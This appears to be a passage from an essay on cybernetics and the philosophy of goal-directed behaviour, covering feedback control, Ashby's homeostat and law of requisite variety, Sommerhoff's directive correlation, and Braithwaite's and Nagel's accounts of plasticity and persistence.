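The outcome is therefore a weighted average of the target and the outside temperature. With a gain of 9, the target has nine-tenths of the weight. If the target is 20 degrees and the outside temperature is 10, the room settles at 19. If the outside temperature rises to 20, the room settles at 20, so a disturbance of 10 degrees moves the outcome by 1 degree.

The heater adds 9 degrees on the colder day only because an error of 1 degree remains. If the error vanished, the heater would shut off. A higher gain shrinks the error, to a tenth of a degree when G is 99, but cannot eliminate it under this rule.

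If the heater loses half its power on the day when d = 10, the room cools from 19 to about 18.2. If its setting had stayed at 9, the room would have fallen to 14.5. The best argument for the cybernetic view is that a system that responds to its remaining error can compensate for causes nobody foresaw, because they all reach it as the same kind of error. It can't compensate for sensing faults, such as a nearby lamp warming the sensor, because these distort the error it measures.

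Another rule does remove the error. Suppose that once a minute the controller reads the temperature and changes the heater's setting by k times the error, and that the room responds before the next reading. The setting stops changing only when the room is exactly at the target. Since each correction warms or cools the room by k times the error, an error of e becomes (1 − k)e a minute later. The value of k determines what happens to a room that starts 4 degrees too cold.

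| k | Degrees below target, minute by minute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 |

With the middle value, the room overshoots the target but then settles. With the largest, it swings further each time, even though every correction is in the right direction, because the corrections are too big for readings that come only once a minute. The proportional rule has the same weakness. The formula for y gives the temperature at which the room can settle, but if the controller acts on a reading one minute old, a gain of 9 turns a deviation of 1 degree from that temperature into a deviation of 9 degrees on the other side. Strong feedback keeps an outcome steady only if the information arrives quickly enough or something damps the swings.

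Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots it. The error on the other side is then larger, so the machine turns back harder, overshoots by more, and eventually misses the light. They compare this with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. He seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. But delayed signals, overly strong corrections and poor damping would all produce similar swings, so we cannot tell from the swings which of these the cerebellum normally prevents.

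Neither the patient nor the machine reaches the target, but the target still explains each turn, because the error at each moment is measured from it. Tugby counts such a machine as goal-directed even if it never recovers.

### Essential variables and the homeostat

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby started from *essential variables*, quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar that must stay within certain limits for an animal to survive. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. The constant outcome is therefore a range within which the exact values can vary.

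Ashby built the *homeostat* in the late 1940s to show how a system could find such behaviour for itself. The machine had four units, each with a pivoting needle. The position of each needle determined the electric current its unit sent to the others, and the currents from the other units moved the needle. The essential variables were the needle positions, which had to stay near the centre.

When the connections were suitable, ordinary feedback returned the needles to the centre after a push. Otherwise, the needles ran off to one side. When a needle went past its limit, a switch in that unit moved to another of its twenty-five positions, which changed how the unit responded to incoming currents. Ashby had taken the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. The switches went on stepping until the machine reached a combination that kept the needles near the centre. If Ashby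 reversed a connection, so that a correction became a push in the wrong direction, the machine would go through new settings until it was stable again.

An ordinary thermostat cannot adapt to this kind of change, such as having its heater converted to a cooler. If it had a second loop like Ashby's, which changed the rule whenever the room left the range from 15 to 25 degrees, it could eventually arrive at the opposite rule. Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it has one loop that corrects the outcome and a second that changes the first loop when that loop fails.

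The second loop has no information about which setting would be better, so the search can be slow. Four switches with twenty-five positions each give 390,625 combinations. If only one worked and the machine tried one a second at random, it would need about four and a half days on average. The real machine found new settings much faster because many combinations were stable. An animal that might die during the search has less time. The homeostat is also a poor model of survival because nothing happens to it if a needle stays at the edge, and the needle positions were essential variables only because Ashby had chosen them.

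### How many responses a regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked how far a regulator could succeed, whatever its mechanism. His answer, the *law of requisite variety*, compares the number of different disturbances with the number of different responses. Joslyn defines *variety* as a measure of the distinctions that are present or possible. The simplest measure is the number of distinct states.

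Suppose that the outside warmth can take four values and the heater has only two settings. The table gives the temperature of the room.

| Outside warmth | Setting of 5 | Setting of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 25 | 30 |

No temperature appears twice in the same column, so each setting can produce the target of 20 degrees in only one kind of weather, and two settings can produce it in at most two of the four. The controller can get 15, 20, 20 and 25 by using the higher setting on the two colder days and the lower one on the two warmer days. If it alternates between the settings, it gets 15, 15, 25 and 25. These are only two different outcomes, the fewest possible, but neither is the target. The law limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of outcomes, but it does not guarantee that the remaining outcomes include the target.

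The general rule for such a table is that the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. When some disturbances are more common than others, the same idea applies to uncertainty, which we can measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, two bits between four, and three bits between eight. If H stands for the uncertainty about something, then

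H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

The proof relies on different disturbances producing different outcomes when the response is held fixed. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so the two together must carry at least as much information as the disturbance does. Eight equally likely disturbances carry three bits and four responses can carry at most two, so at least one bit of variation is left in the outcome, whatever rule the regulator uses to choose its responses. At best there will be two outcomes, each following four of the eight disturbances.

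The proof assumes that, with the response fixed, different disturbances give different outcomes. Thick walls can make this false. If the room would be equally warm on two different days at the same setting, the controller doesn't need a separate response for each. The law also counts every difference in the outcome, even those that don't matter. If any temperature from 15 to 25 is acceptable, the two settings in the table are enough for all four kinds of day, although neither is enough alone. Finally, a response includes everything the regulator can do before the outcome matters, so a regulator that can choose among four settings twice in succession has sixteen possible responses.

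Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee success. A heater with eight settings is no better than one with a single setting if it receives no information about which disturbance has occurred.

The law follows from counting, so no experiment on animals could refute it. It explains why persistence always has limits. A system with a limited repertoire can fully cancel only a limited set of disturbances, unless its surroundings absorb some of them or it can tolerate some variation in the outcome. The dung beetle without its front legs, for example, has no response left that will work. A definition of persistence can therefore legitimately mention a range of disturbances, because every real system has one. A system needs more responses, or better information about when to use them, to widen that range.

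### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found most of the 1943 definitions too weak. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. The 1943 essay never defines "correlation", and in ordinary use any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated, so nearly every process ends in a "definite correlation" with something. A clock that happens to break at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a final condition correlated in time with an event, so it would count as purposeful. Fixing a weight to one side of a roulette wheel would likewise give the wheel a purpose.

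In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the essay. Their main reply was an example, quoted at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls were driving it instead of a person. They held that we should be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about what kind of thing is acting.

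They also denied that a machine's purpose is just its designer's. For example, a weapon might seek out and kill innocent people against its designer's intentions, and its purpose would then differ from anything he wanted.

In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that they had made their position clearer, but he still disagreed, arguing that purposeful behaviour involves a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He also noted that Perry had examined virtually the same thesis in 1917, using the same example, a thermostat.

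Taylor was right to criticise the definition of a goal. "Correlation" lets in too many cases, and "final condition" wrongly excludes a thermostat, which never reaches one because it has to keep correcting as long as the weather changes. But the narrower definition of teleological behaviour, as behaviour controlled by the remaining error, does exclude the broken clock. If someone moves its hands to three, they stay there, because nothing about the clock depends on how far the hands are from midnight.

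The weighted wheel is a harder case for the feedback definition, because it comes to rest with its heavy side down from any starting position and swings back if someone nudges it. Taylor explained negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it to oppose what it is doing, which nearly describes the wheel. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the wheel as passive, since it does not supply its own energy, but the same rule excludes the gliding vulture. The feedback definition therefore needs a better account of what separates a controller from something that merely settles into a resting state.

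Rosenblueth and Wiener had the stronger case on the role of the designer. The weapon's behaviour does not depend on what its maker intended, and its victims could find out what it pursues by moving and seeing whether it follows. The car example shows that a mechanical driver can pursue the man in the same way as a human one, but not, as they wanted, that pursuit is all there is to the human driver's purpose. It also does not explain how to describe a search for something that does not exist and so can send no signals.

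### Compensating before an error appears

Control by error may not be necessary for goal-directedness, even if it is sufficient. A controller that measures the outside temperature d and sets the heater to u = 20 − d uses no feedback from the room. As long as the heater delivers the heat it is set to, this controller keeps the room at exactly 20 whatever the outside temperature. With the proportional controller with a gain of 9, the room falls to 18.5 when d = 5, so the controller without feedback does better if the test is outcome invariance.

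If the heater loses half its power on a day when d = 10, the controller that measures only the weather leaves the room at 15, while the one with feedback keeps it at about 18.2. Acting in advance works well against disturbances that the system can detect and already has the right response to, but feedback works better when the cause is unknown or the system itself has changed.

Ashby pointed out a problem with control by error. The regulator receives information about a disturbance only through the disturbance's effect on the outcome, so the better it protects the outcome, the less information it receives. It also can't respond until the disturbance has had some effect. This matters little when heating a room, but an animal that responds to predators only after being bitten is unlikely to survive for long. The human body avoids some of this delay by starting to shiver when the skin gets cold,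 before its core temperature has fallen.

In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin defends a strong form of the feedback view, on which organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive. A defender of this view could say that the snake's strike is one step in a longer process. If the snake misses, it still sees the frog and can strike again, so the error controls the series of strikes even though it cannot control any one of them. This is a good answer for behaviour that an animal repeats, but it is less convincing for a young bird that flies south before its first winter. The bird leaves before the cold has harmed it and has no earlier winter to learn from. We could also call it feedback when natural selection removed birds that left too late, but that process acted on the bird's ancestors and not on this bird's flight.

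Feedback is therefore only one way to produce a constant outcome, though probably the most dependable when disturbances are unfamiliar. The bird, the weather-measuring controller and the thermostat all offset disturbances, but only the thermostat has to wait until a disturbance has produced an error.

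## Directive correlation

Defining goals by error correction leaves out the migrating bird and the heater that measures only the weather. In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) proposed a definition that can cover them as well as the thermostat. He wanted to understand how atoms that blindly obey the laws of physics can make up living things whose activities look purposeful. His answer was a causal pattern he called *directive correlation*.

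Perry's formula, E + R = C, does not explain how a response can suit conditions that have not arrived yet. On Sommerhoff's account, the response and the conditions match because both depend on something earlier. For the bird, this is the time of year. Shortening days prompt it to leave, and the same change of season brings the cold some weeks later.

### The definition

The definition refers to three successive times. At t0, a variable C takes one of several possible values. At t1, the system makes a response R while its environment is in a state E. At t2, an outcome G occurs. Sommerhoff called C the *coenetic variable*, from a Greek word for "common", because R and E both depend on it.

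In paraphrase, R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if there is a set of possible values of C for which three things are true:

1. If C had taken a different value in the set, both R and E would have been different.
2. Whichever value in the set C had taken, the resulting R and E would together have caused G.
3. A response that goes with one value of C would not have caused G in an environment that goes with another.

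The *goal condition*, which Sommerhoff called the focal condition, is the relation that must hold between R and E for G to occur. We can write it as F(R, E) = 0. If r(C) and e(C) are the response and the environment that follow from each value of C, the second requirement becomes

F(r(C), e(C)) = 0 for every C in the set

Sommerhoff also required that R and E be able in principle to vary independently, which was meant to exclude cases such as a ball settling in a bowl.

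C has only one value on any occasion, so most of the definition concerns what would have happened if C had had a different value. This makes the word "correlation" a little misleading, since statisticians measure correlations over many actual cases. An act that is never repeated can still be directively correlated with its environment, and a long run of lucky successes does not qualify.

The definition also requires the later outcome G. A falling barometer and an approaching storm have a common cause, a drop in air pressure, but they are not directively correlated because they do not combine to produce an outcome. If a sailor sees the barometer fall and takes in sail, the amount of sail and the strength of the wind both depend on the pressure, and together they determine whether the ship makes good speed without capsizing. The sailor's response is therefore directively correlated with the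 wind.

### A gunner and a moving ship

Suppose a gunner sights a ship at t0 on a bearing of 10, 20 or 30 degrees. He fires almost at once, at t1, and the shell lands at t2. The ship moves 5 degrees while the shell is in the air, so he must aim at 15, 25 or 35 degrees to hit it.

The coenetic variable C is the bearing at which the gunner sights the ship, and the response R is his aim. The environment E is the ship's course when he fires. We label that course by the bearing the ship will reach when the shell lands, so E = C + 5. The goal condition is R − E = 0. The table compares this gunner with one who always aims at 25.

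| Ship's bearing when sighted | Ship's bearing when the shell lands | First gunner's aim | Second gunner's aim | Second gunner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 25 | Misses by 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Hits |
| 30 | 35 | 35 | 25 | Misses by 10 |

The first gunner's rule is R = C + 5, so R − E is zero in every row. For the second gunner, R − E = 25 − (C + 5) = 20 − C, which is zero only when C is 20. If the ship appears at 20, both men fire in the same direction and hit, but only the first man's hit is directively correlated with the ship's course. The second would have missed if the ship had appeared at either of the other bearings. A third gunner who picks one of the three aims at random has a 1 in 27 chance of hitting three ships in a row, and those hits would not be directively correlated either.

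A causal diagram needs only four arrows. Two run from the sighted bearing, one to the ship's course and the other, through the gunner's eyes and hands, to his aim. The other two run from the course and the aim to the hit. The aim suits the ship's future position, although only its past position affects the aim. No arrow leads back from the hit, so the gunner needs no feedback from the goal, such as learning where his shell fell.

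The disadvantage is that the gunner cannot allow for anything that happens after he sights the ship. If he sights it at position 20 and it turns back as he fires, it will be at 15 when his shell lands at 25. A torpedo that steers by sound would follow the turn.

The torpedo fits the definition too. Each time it detects the ship's sound, the ship's bearing at that moment is a new coenetic variable, which affects both the rudder's next movement and the ship's next position. We can therefore describe feedback as a rapid series of short directive correlations, each reflecting what has happened since the last. Feedback, which the founders of cybernetics identified as a mechanism that produces constant outcomes, is one of many mechanisms that can produce the relation Sommerhoff defined.

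### Degrees and nesting

Directive correlation comes in degrees because it can hold over a larger or smaller set of values of C. A gunner who can hit ships sighted anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees has more of it than one who can hit them only from 10 to 30. A gunner who always aims at 25 degrees has none, since he succeeds for only one value of C.

Comparisons are harder when neither range contains the other. One gunner may cope with every bearing but only one speed of ship, and another with every speed but only a few bearings. The definition doesn't rank them, so we would have to decide how much each combination of bearing and speed matters, or find out how often each occurs.

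The range also depends on how much information about C reaches the response. If a lookout can call only "left" or "right", the gunner can choose between at most two aims and will hit at most two of the three ships. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives Ashby's general version of this limit, which is that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of the book's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. The engine orders carry about 0.63 bits a second and the rudder orders about 5.64. If experience shows that these controls are enough to keep the ship safe, then the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second.

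Ashby used the same reasoning to explain why the higher animals have sensitive skins and responsive nervous systems, and why they often seek novelty in play. This seems paradoxical because disturbances threaten an animal's survival, so we might expect animals to shut out as much of the world's variety as they can. Ashby argued that some of this variety is useful as information, because the animal can use it to block the effects of the rest. In Sommerhoff's terms, an animal that cannot detect the coenetic variable cannot prepare for the conditions that follow from it.

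One directive correlation can also form part of another. Before firing, the gunner must swing the barrel to the right aim from wherever it is pointing. To reach 25, he turns it 25 degrees one way from 0, or 15 degrees the other way from 40. In this smaller correlation, the coenetic variable is the barrel's starting position and the outcome is the barrel pointing at 25. That outcome is the response in the larger correlation, whose outcome is a hit. The man who always aims at 25 can do the smaller task perfectly and still have no directive correlation in the larger one.

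### Behaviour, learning and evolution

Sommerhoff applied the definition to short, medium and long time spans, which correspond roughly to behaviour, learning and evolution. The gunner's shot, which takes seconds, is a short-span case, and learning is a medium-span one. When a rat learns which arm of a maze holds food, the coenetic variable is the food's position during training. It affects where the rat later goes and, if nobody moves the food, where the food later is. If the food had been in the other arm all along, the rat would have learned to go there instead.

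In evolution the span covers many generations. The colour of the bark in a forest affects which moths birds find and eat, and so the colour of the moths' descendants. The bark usually stays much the same, so the descendants match the trees they rest on and birds overlook them. If the bark had been darker, the moths would probably be darker too, as long as darker varieties had arisen.

Correlations over longer periods can set up shorter ones. The snowshoe hare's moult to a white winter coat depends on day length. Day length and snow both follow the seasons, so for most of the hare's history the coat and the snow arrived at about the same time. When a warm year delays the snow, the hare turns white on brown ground, because evolution fitted its moult to past winters, when day length was a good guide to snow.

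The long-span cases less clearly involve goals. A moth's colour, like a stag's antlers, has a function but no goal. Sommerhoff's definition captures what a well-aimed shot and a well-camouflaged moth have in common, but it does not distinguish goals from functions. The hare's moult is closer to the borderline because it is a process that happens at a particular time and can go wrong on a particular occasion.

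### Who took up the idea

The embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed Sommerhoff's *Analytical biology* in *Nature* under the title *The Logic of Adaptation* (1951), which describes the subject more clearly than the book's own title. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who later developed attachment theory, signed and annotated a copy of the book that is now in the Wellcome Collection. Ernest Nagel drew on Sommerhoff for his account of goal-directed systems.

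Ashby took up the idea in most detail. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he reproduced Sommerhoff's diagram and matched its terms to his own, with the caution "If I am not misinterpreting him". The coenetic variable corresponds to Ashby's disturbance, the later occurrence G corresponds to his outcome, and both men used the term "response". Ashby matched the environmental circumstances E to his *table*, which gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. This match is looser than the others because the table stays fixed while E changes with C, so a particular state of the environment is more like one row of the table.

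Ashby's version is also more permissive than Sommerhoff's. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please any of the three guests by serving gin to Mrs B and sherry to either man. But this fails Sommerhoff's first requirement, because the butler's response is the same for Mr A and Mr C, and the third, because the drink he would serve one man would also suit the other.

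The butler clearly adapts to his guests, so these requirements seem too strict. We could treat the two men as a single value of C, since the difference between them does not affect which drink to serve. Or we could require only that no single response would have worked for every value in the set. The butler meets this weaker requirement because none of his three drinks would suit every guest. The gunner who always aims at 25 still fails, because his one response does not secure a hit from every bearing.

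Ashby returned to the idea several times in his private journal, whose index lists pages from 1958 to 1963 under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*. He first rewrote it in set theory, alongside coordination and regulation. In 1959 he noted another way of writing it and considered it in time, and in 1960 he worked an example with matrices. In 1961 he gave it an algebraic form and looked for a way to reach it from simple equilibrium. That year he also filed a remark under it that people often forget planning must have a goal. In 1963 he connected it with the correction of noise.

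That last connection has a precedent in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where Ashby compared a regulator to a channel that corrects errors in a message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved that such a channel can remove only as much noise as its capacity allows. In a regulator, the disturbance corresponds to the noise, and the message is that nothing has changed.

Fred Emery and Eric Trist, social scientists at the Tavistock Institute in London, applied directive correlation to organisations. A firm that starts training engineers years before it needs them is like the gunner who aims ahead of the ship. If an early trend drives both the firm's training and the later demand for engineers, the two will match. But a firm's surroundings include other firms, which notice the same trend and also respond to one another. Emery and Trist called an environment "turbulent"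 when the combined actions of many organisations set off changes that none of them can foresee. In such an environment, it is hard to predict later conditions from an early trend. They thought shared values could help organisations cope, because members who hold them behave more predictably towards one another.

### Who chooses the goal condition and the range

To apply the definition, someone has to specify G and the set of values of C, so a critic could say that the goal depends on the observer. The choice does affect the answer. The gunner who always aims at 25 shows directive correlation with respect to getting the barrel to 25, but not with respect to hitting the ship. Ashby made a similar point about a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The light's angle to the ground varies widely, but its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. Both descriptions are true, and they do not conflict,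 because they refer to different variables.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the observer a larger part. When many starting states lead to the same goal, some part of the world loses information about the starting state, and so loses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For example, a football that may be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. On Samengo's view, goal-directed behaviour occurs exactly where an open subsystem loses entropy in this way. Picking out such a subsystem is a creative task that brains perform naturally.

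The gunner example shows why the choice of subsystem matters. If the three bearings are equally likely, there are about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about where the ship will appear. With the first gunner, the distance between shell and ship keeps none of this uncertainty, but the direction of the barrel keeps all of it, because the barrel has to follow the ship. An observer who watched only the barrel would see it take three different positions and might never discover that the distance between shell and ship stayed constant.

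So far the objection does little harm, because an observer can still test whether the gunner hits the ship at each bearing, just as they can check with a thermometer whether a room stays at 20 degrees. A more serious difficulty is that we can make up a goal condition to fit almost any rule. Suppose a confused gunner aims at 35, 15 and 25 degrees when the ship will be at 15, 25 and 35. His first shell lands 20 degrees ahead of the ship, and the other two land 10 degrees behind it. If G is "the shell lands either 20 degrees ahead or 10 degrees behind", his three pairings of aim and position all meet it, and none of the other six possible pairings does. By the letter of the definition, his aim is then directively correlated with the ship's course.

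G should probably be a single kind of event, such as a hit, and not a list put together afterwards, but the definition does not say what makes something a single kind of event. A better test is to extend the range of C. For a ship sighted at 40, which will move to 45, the goal of hitting it predicts an aim of 45. The made-up goal allows either 65 or 35 and gives no reason to expect one over the other. A goal condition that correctly predicts responses to new values of C has support that a made-up one lacks.

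Different goals also imply different patterns of response, as *Final models* (2023) illustrates with a heating system. The room is cold if the weather is bad and the heating is off, hot if the weather is good and the heating is on, and warm otherwise. The table shows which combinations an observer should expect under three possible goals.

| Weather | Heating | Room | Goal: warm | Goal: never hot | Goal: never cold |
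|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | No | Yes | No |
| Bad | On | Warm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good | Off | Warm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good | On | Hot | No | No | Yes |

If the occupant wants the room to be warm, the heating must depend on the weather, although neither affects the other directly. A single sunny day with the heating on would refute this hypothesis. An occupant who cares only about the electricity bill would respond to the bill and ignore the weather.

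The example also shows that directive correlation can miss a goal. An occupant whose only goal is never to be cold can leave the heating on all year. The room is then never cold, but the heating does not vary with the weather, so the two are not directively correlated. To detect the goal, we would have to vary something else, for example by breaking the heater and seeing whether the occupant repairs it or lights a fire.

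Sometimes the goal condition is a variable within the system. Ashby described a regulator that obeys a controller and receives both the disturbance and an instruction about which outcome to produce. Suppose an officer can order the gunner either to hit the ship or to fire a warning shot 10 degrees ahead of it. For a warning shot, the gunner should aim at 25, 35 or 45 degrees. We can discover the goal by changing the order and watching how the aims shift. The officer's choice of goal, unlike an observer's, affects where the shells land.

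The choice of range is easier to defend. If the set contains only the bearing of 20, the definition does not apply, because C has no alternative values. If it contains every possible bearing, speed and kind of weather, no gunner will qualify. But we can keep moving the ship until the gunner starts to miss, then report the limits we find, instead of settling on one set in advance.

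## Braithwaite and Nagel on the organisation of goal-directed systems

Sommerhoff measured directive correlation by the range of conditions over which it holds. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite built an account of goals around such a range, first in a 1947 paper and then in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher Ernest Nagel added a description of how a system's parts must work together for it to succeed across the range. Philosophers who discuss persistence and plasticity still start from these two accounts. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, defines having a goal as having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach some state, taking plasticity from Braithwaite and persistence from Nagel.

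Braithwaite addressed the old worry about explaining a present event by a future one. He did not think deliberate action raised this problem. Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of someone going to a grocer's for fresh pasta. The desire for pasta and the belief that the shop sells it come before the trip, and they explain it even if the pasta has sold out. But a homing torpedo is also goal-directed, and it has no desires or beliefs to explain its behaviour.

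### Braithwaite's variancy

A *causal chain*, in Braithwaite's account, is a series of events in a system, such as a rat's steps from the entrance of a maze to the food. The *field conditions* are the conditions outside the system that affect it while the chain runs, such as which passages are open. The system's initial state e and the field conditions f together determine the chain, which we can write as c(e, f). The *variancy* is the set of field conditions under which the chain ends in the goal G:

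V = {f : c(e, f) ends in G}

The behaviour is plastic if V has more than one member.

Suppose a maze has a left and a right passage to the food. One rat tries the left passage and, if it is closed, turns back and takes the right. Another rat only ever tries the left.

| Left passage | Right passage | Rat that tries both | Rat that tries only the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Food, by the left | Food, by the left |
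| Open | Closed | Food, by the left | Food, by the left |
| Closed | Open | Food, by the right | No food |
| Closed | Closed | No food | No food |

The rat that tries only the left has a variancy with a single member, "left open". The right passage has no effect on this rat, so the state of that passage is not one of its field conditions. The rat may look plastic because it reaches the food in two rows, but it does the same thing in both. The other rat's variancy has two members, "left open" and "left closed, right open".

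Braithwaite cared more about the variety of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal than about the variety of routes it takes. Macfarlane's rats swam through a maze and later waded along the same path, so they were plastic with respect to water depth.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that anyone can enlarge a variancy by describing the conditions more finely. In Kodaj's version of the objection, a rat that finds the food from only one starting state can be credited with many, if states that differ by a single molecule count as separate. Kodaj replies that we must describe the end and the activity leading to it at the same level of detail. A more direct remedy is to count only differences that the rat has to compensate for, such as a closed passage.

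We can learn a variancy by deduction or by induction. An engineer can deduce a torpedo's variancy from its design and the laws of physics before anyone launches it. Nobody can yet do this for a rat, so we note the conditions in which this rat, or others like it, have reached the food, and infer that they will do so again in similar conditions.

Knowing the variancy lets us predict the end without knowing the route. Suppose that an experimenter will close one of the two passages tonight but has not said which. We can predict that the rat that tries both will reach the food, though not which way it will go. If P is the set of conditions that might occur, the prediction requires only that

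P ⊆ V

so that every condition that might occur is in the variancy. If the experimenter might close both passages, P is no longer contained in V, and we cannot make the prediction.

According to Salmon, Braithwaite thought that explaining a torpedo's turns by its target is shorthand for a more complicated causal explanation, and not very interesting philosophically. He thought that explaining a rat's turns by the food is worthwhile because nobody can give the full physical and chemical explanation, though he saw no reason to think one impossible.

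Someone could object that this is prediction and not explanation, since knowing that a rat will reach the food doesn't explain how it finds its way. The objection is fair for the rat's ability as a whole but less convincing for a single turn, because the fact that the left passage was closed and the right one led to the food does seem to explain why the rat went right.

Induction also limits what we can say about new conditions. Israel Scheffler, whom Tugby quotes, pointed out that on such a view we ascribe goals from the conditions in which similar behaviour occurred in the past, which is a problem when a system rarely or never reaches its goal.

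### Nagel's scheme and the water in the blood

Braithwaite's definition does not require a system to help bring about its own goal. A suitcase usually reaches its owner despite delays, storms and changes of plane, because airline staff reroute it. The staff are outside the suitcase and affect it, so their actions belong to its field conditions. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes the suitcase plastic with respect to reaching its owner. Nagel's account excludes the suitcase because no part of it makes up for a missed connection, though the account might include the suitcase and the staff together as one system.

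Tugby sets out Nagel's scheme in detail. Let S be a system and G a state that it is in or can reach. S has parts A, B and C, whose condition affects whether G holds. If x, y and z describe the condition of these parts at a given time, then (x, y, z) is the state of the system. The definition of goal-directedness describes a sequence:

1. S is in the state (x₀, y₀, z₀), and G holds.
2. A changes to x₁. If B and C stayed as they were, the state would be (x₁, y₀, z₀), and G would not hold. Nagel called such a change a *primary variation*.
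3. B and C change to y₁ and z₁. These are *adaptive variations*. In the new state (x₁, y₁, z₁), G holds again, or S is moving back towards it.

S is "directively organised" with respect to G if its parts are such that adaptive variations follow primary variations in this way across some range. The wider the range, the more directively organised S is. Adding a variable for the environment extends the account to disturbances from outside S.

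In his 1977 lectures, Nagel used the example of the water in human blood, which he put at about 90%. (The figure fits plasma, the liquid part of blood, better than whole blood.) Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes the two main parts of this system as the kidneys, which remove water from the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. When someone drinks or sweats, both rates change, bringing the water content back towards 90%.

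Some invented figures show how the scheme applies. Let w be the water that a person takes in by drinking, s the water lost in sweat, k the water that the kidneys remove and m the water that the muscles release, all in millilitres an hour. The blood's water then changes at the rate

w − s − k + m

and it stays level when this is zero.

| | w | s | k | m | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
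| The person drinks more | 300 | 40 | 80 | 20 | +200 |
| Kidneys and muscles adapt | 300 | 40 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| The person sweats more | 100 | 160 | 80 | 20 | −120 |
| Kidneys and muscles adapt | 100 | 160 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| The kidneys speed up by themselves | 100 | 40 | 140 | 20 | −60 |
| Muscles adapt | 100 | 40 | 140 | 80 | 0 |

Drinking and sweating are changes in the environment of the kidneys and muscles. After a long drink, the kidneys do most of the compensating. If something such as a drug speeds up the kidneys, the primary variation is inside the system, and the muscles compensate for it. Nagel's scheme therefore does not require a division between a controller and the parts it controls. It also does not specify how the system compensates. A body might measure the remaining error, as a thermostat does, or respond to the drink before the water reaches the blood.

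A net change of zero only stops the water content from drifting further. If the kidneys and muscles respond late, they have to overcompensate for a while to bring the water content back to 90%. This is why Nagel counted a system as goal-directed if it was moving back towards G, as well as if it had stayed there.

The range has limits. Suppose the kidneys always remove at least 20 millilitres of water an hour and the muscles can release at most 150. If the person drinks 100 millilitres an hour, the kidneys and muscles can offset at most 100 + 150 − 20 = 230 millilitres of sweat an hour. If the person sweats more than that, the blood loses water until the person gets thirsty and drinks more. Drinking is an outside disturbance if the system is only the kidneys and muscles. If the system is the whole person, drinking is an adaptive variation and the range is much wider, so anyone applying the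 scheme has to say where the system ends.

The compensation comes from the way the body connects its parts, which Nagel illustrated with the Watt governor of a steam engine. The governor has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and narrow the steam valve, which slows the engine again. But if the governor is "not hitched up to the engine", as Nagel put it in a passage that Bedau quotes, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because only the linkage, and no law of nature, ties the two together. Like Sommerhoff, Nagel required the variables of a goal-directed system to be independent in this sense, or *orthogonal*, mainly to exclude passive equilibria.

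On this account, the origin of a system's organisation does not matter. Tugby notes that even a system that came together by accident could arguably be goal-directed, provided its parts compensated in the same way.

### Replacing the word "goal"

Nagel concluded from his scheme that any statement that a system has a certain goal is equivalent to a statement about causes and conditions that doesn't use "goal", "purpose" or similar words. For example, "The goal of the kidneys and muscles is to keep the blood at 90% water" becomes "If drinking, sweating or the rate of either organ changes within certain limits, in a way that would by itself move the blood's water content away from 90%, the organs change their rates in ways that keep it at, or return it to, about 90%."

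On Tugby's reconstruction, Nagel took a part's function to be its contribution to a goal of the system, so anyone who can replace the word "goal" with non-teleological terms can replace "function" too. This would be circular if we had to know the parts' functions before we could find the goal, but we can find the goal first with a test like Powers's.

Braithwaite said only that we have no reason to think a full causal explanation impossible. Nagel, as Salmon explains, argued that physiologists already have one in many cases. He thought that biologists still talk about goals to emphasise the end of a process and what each part contributes to it, whereas a causal explanation emphasises the conditions that set the process off.

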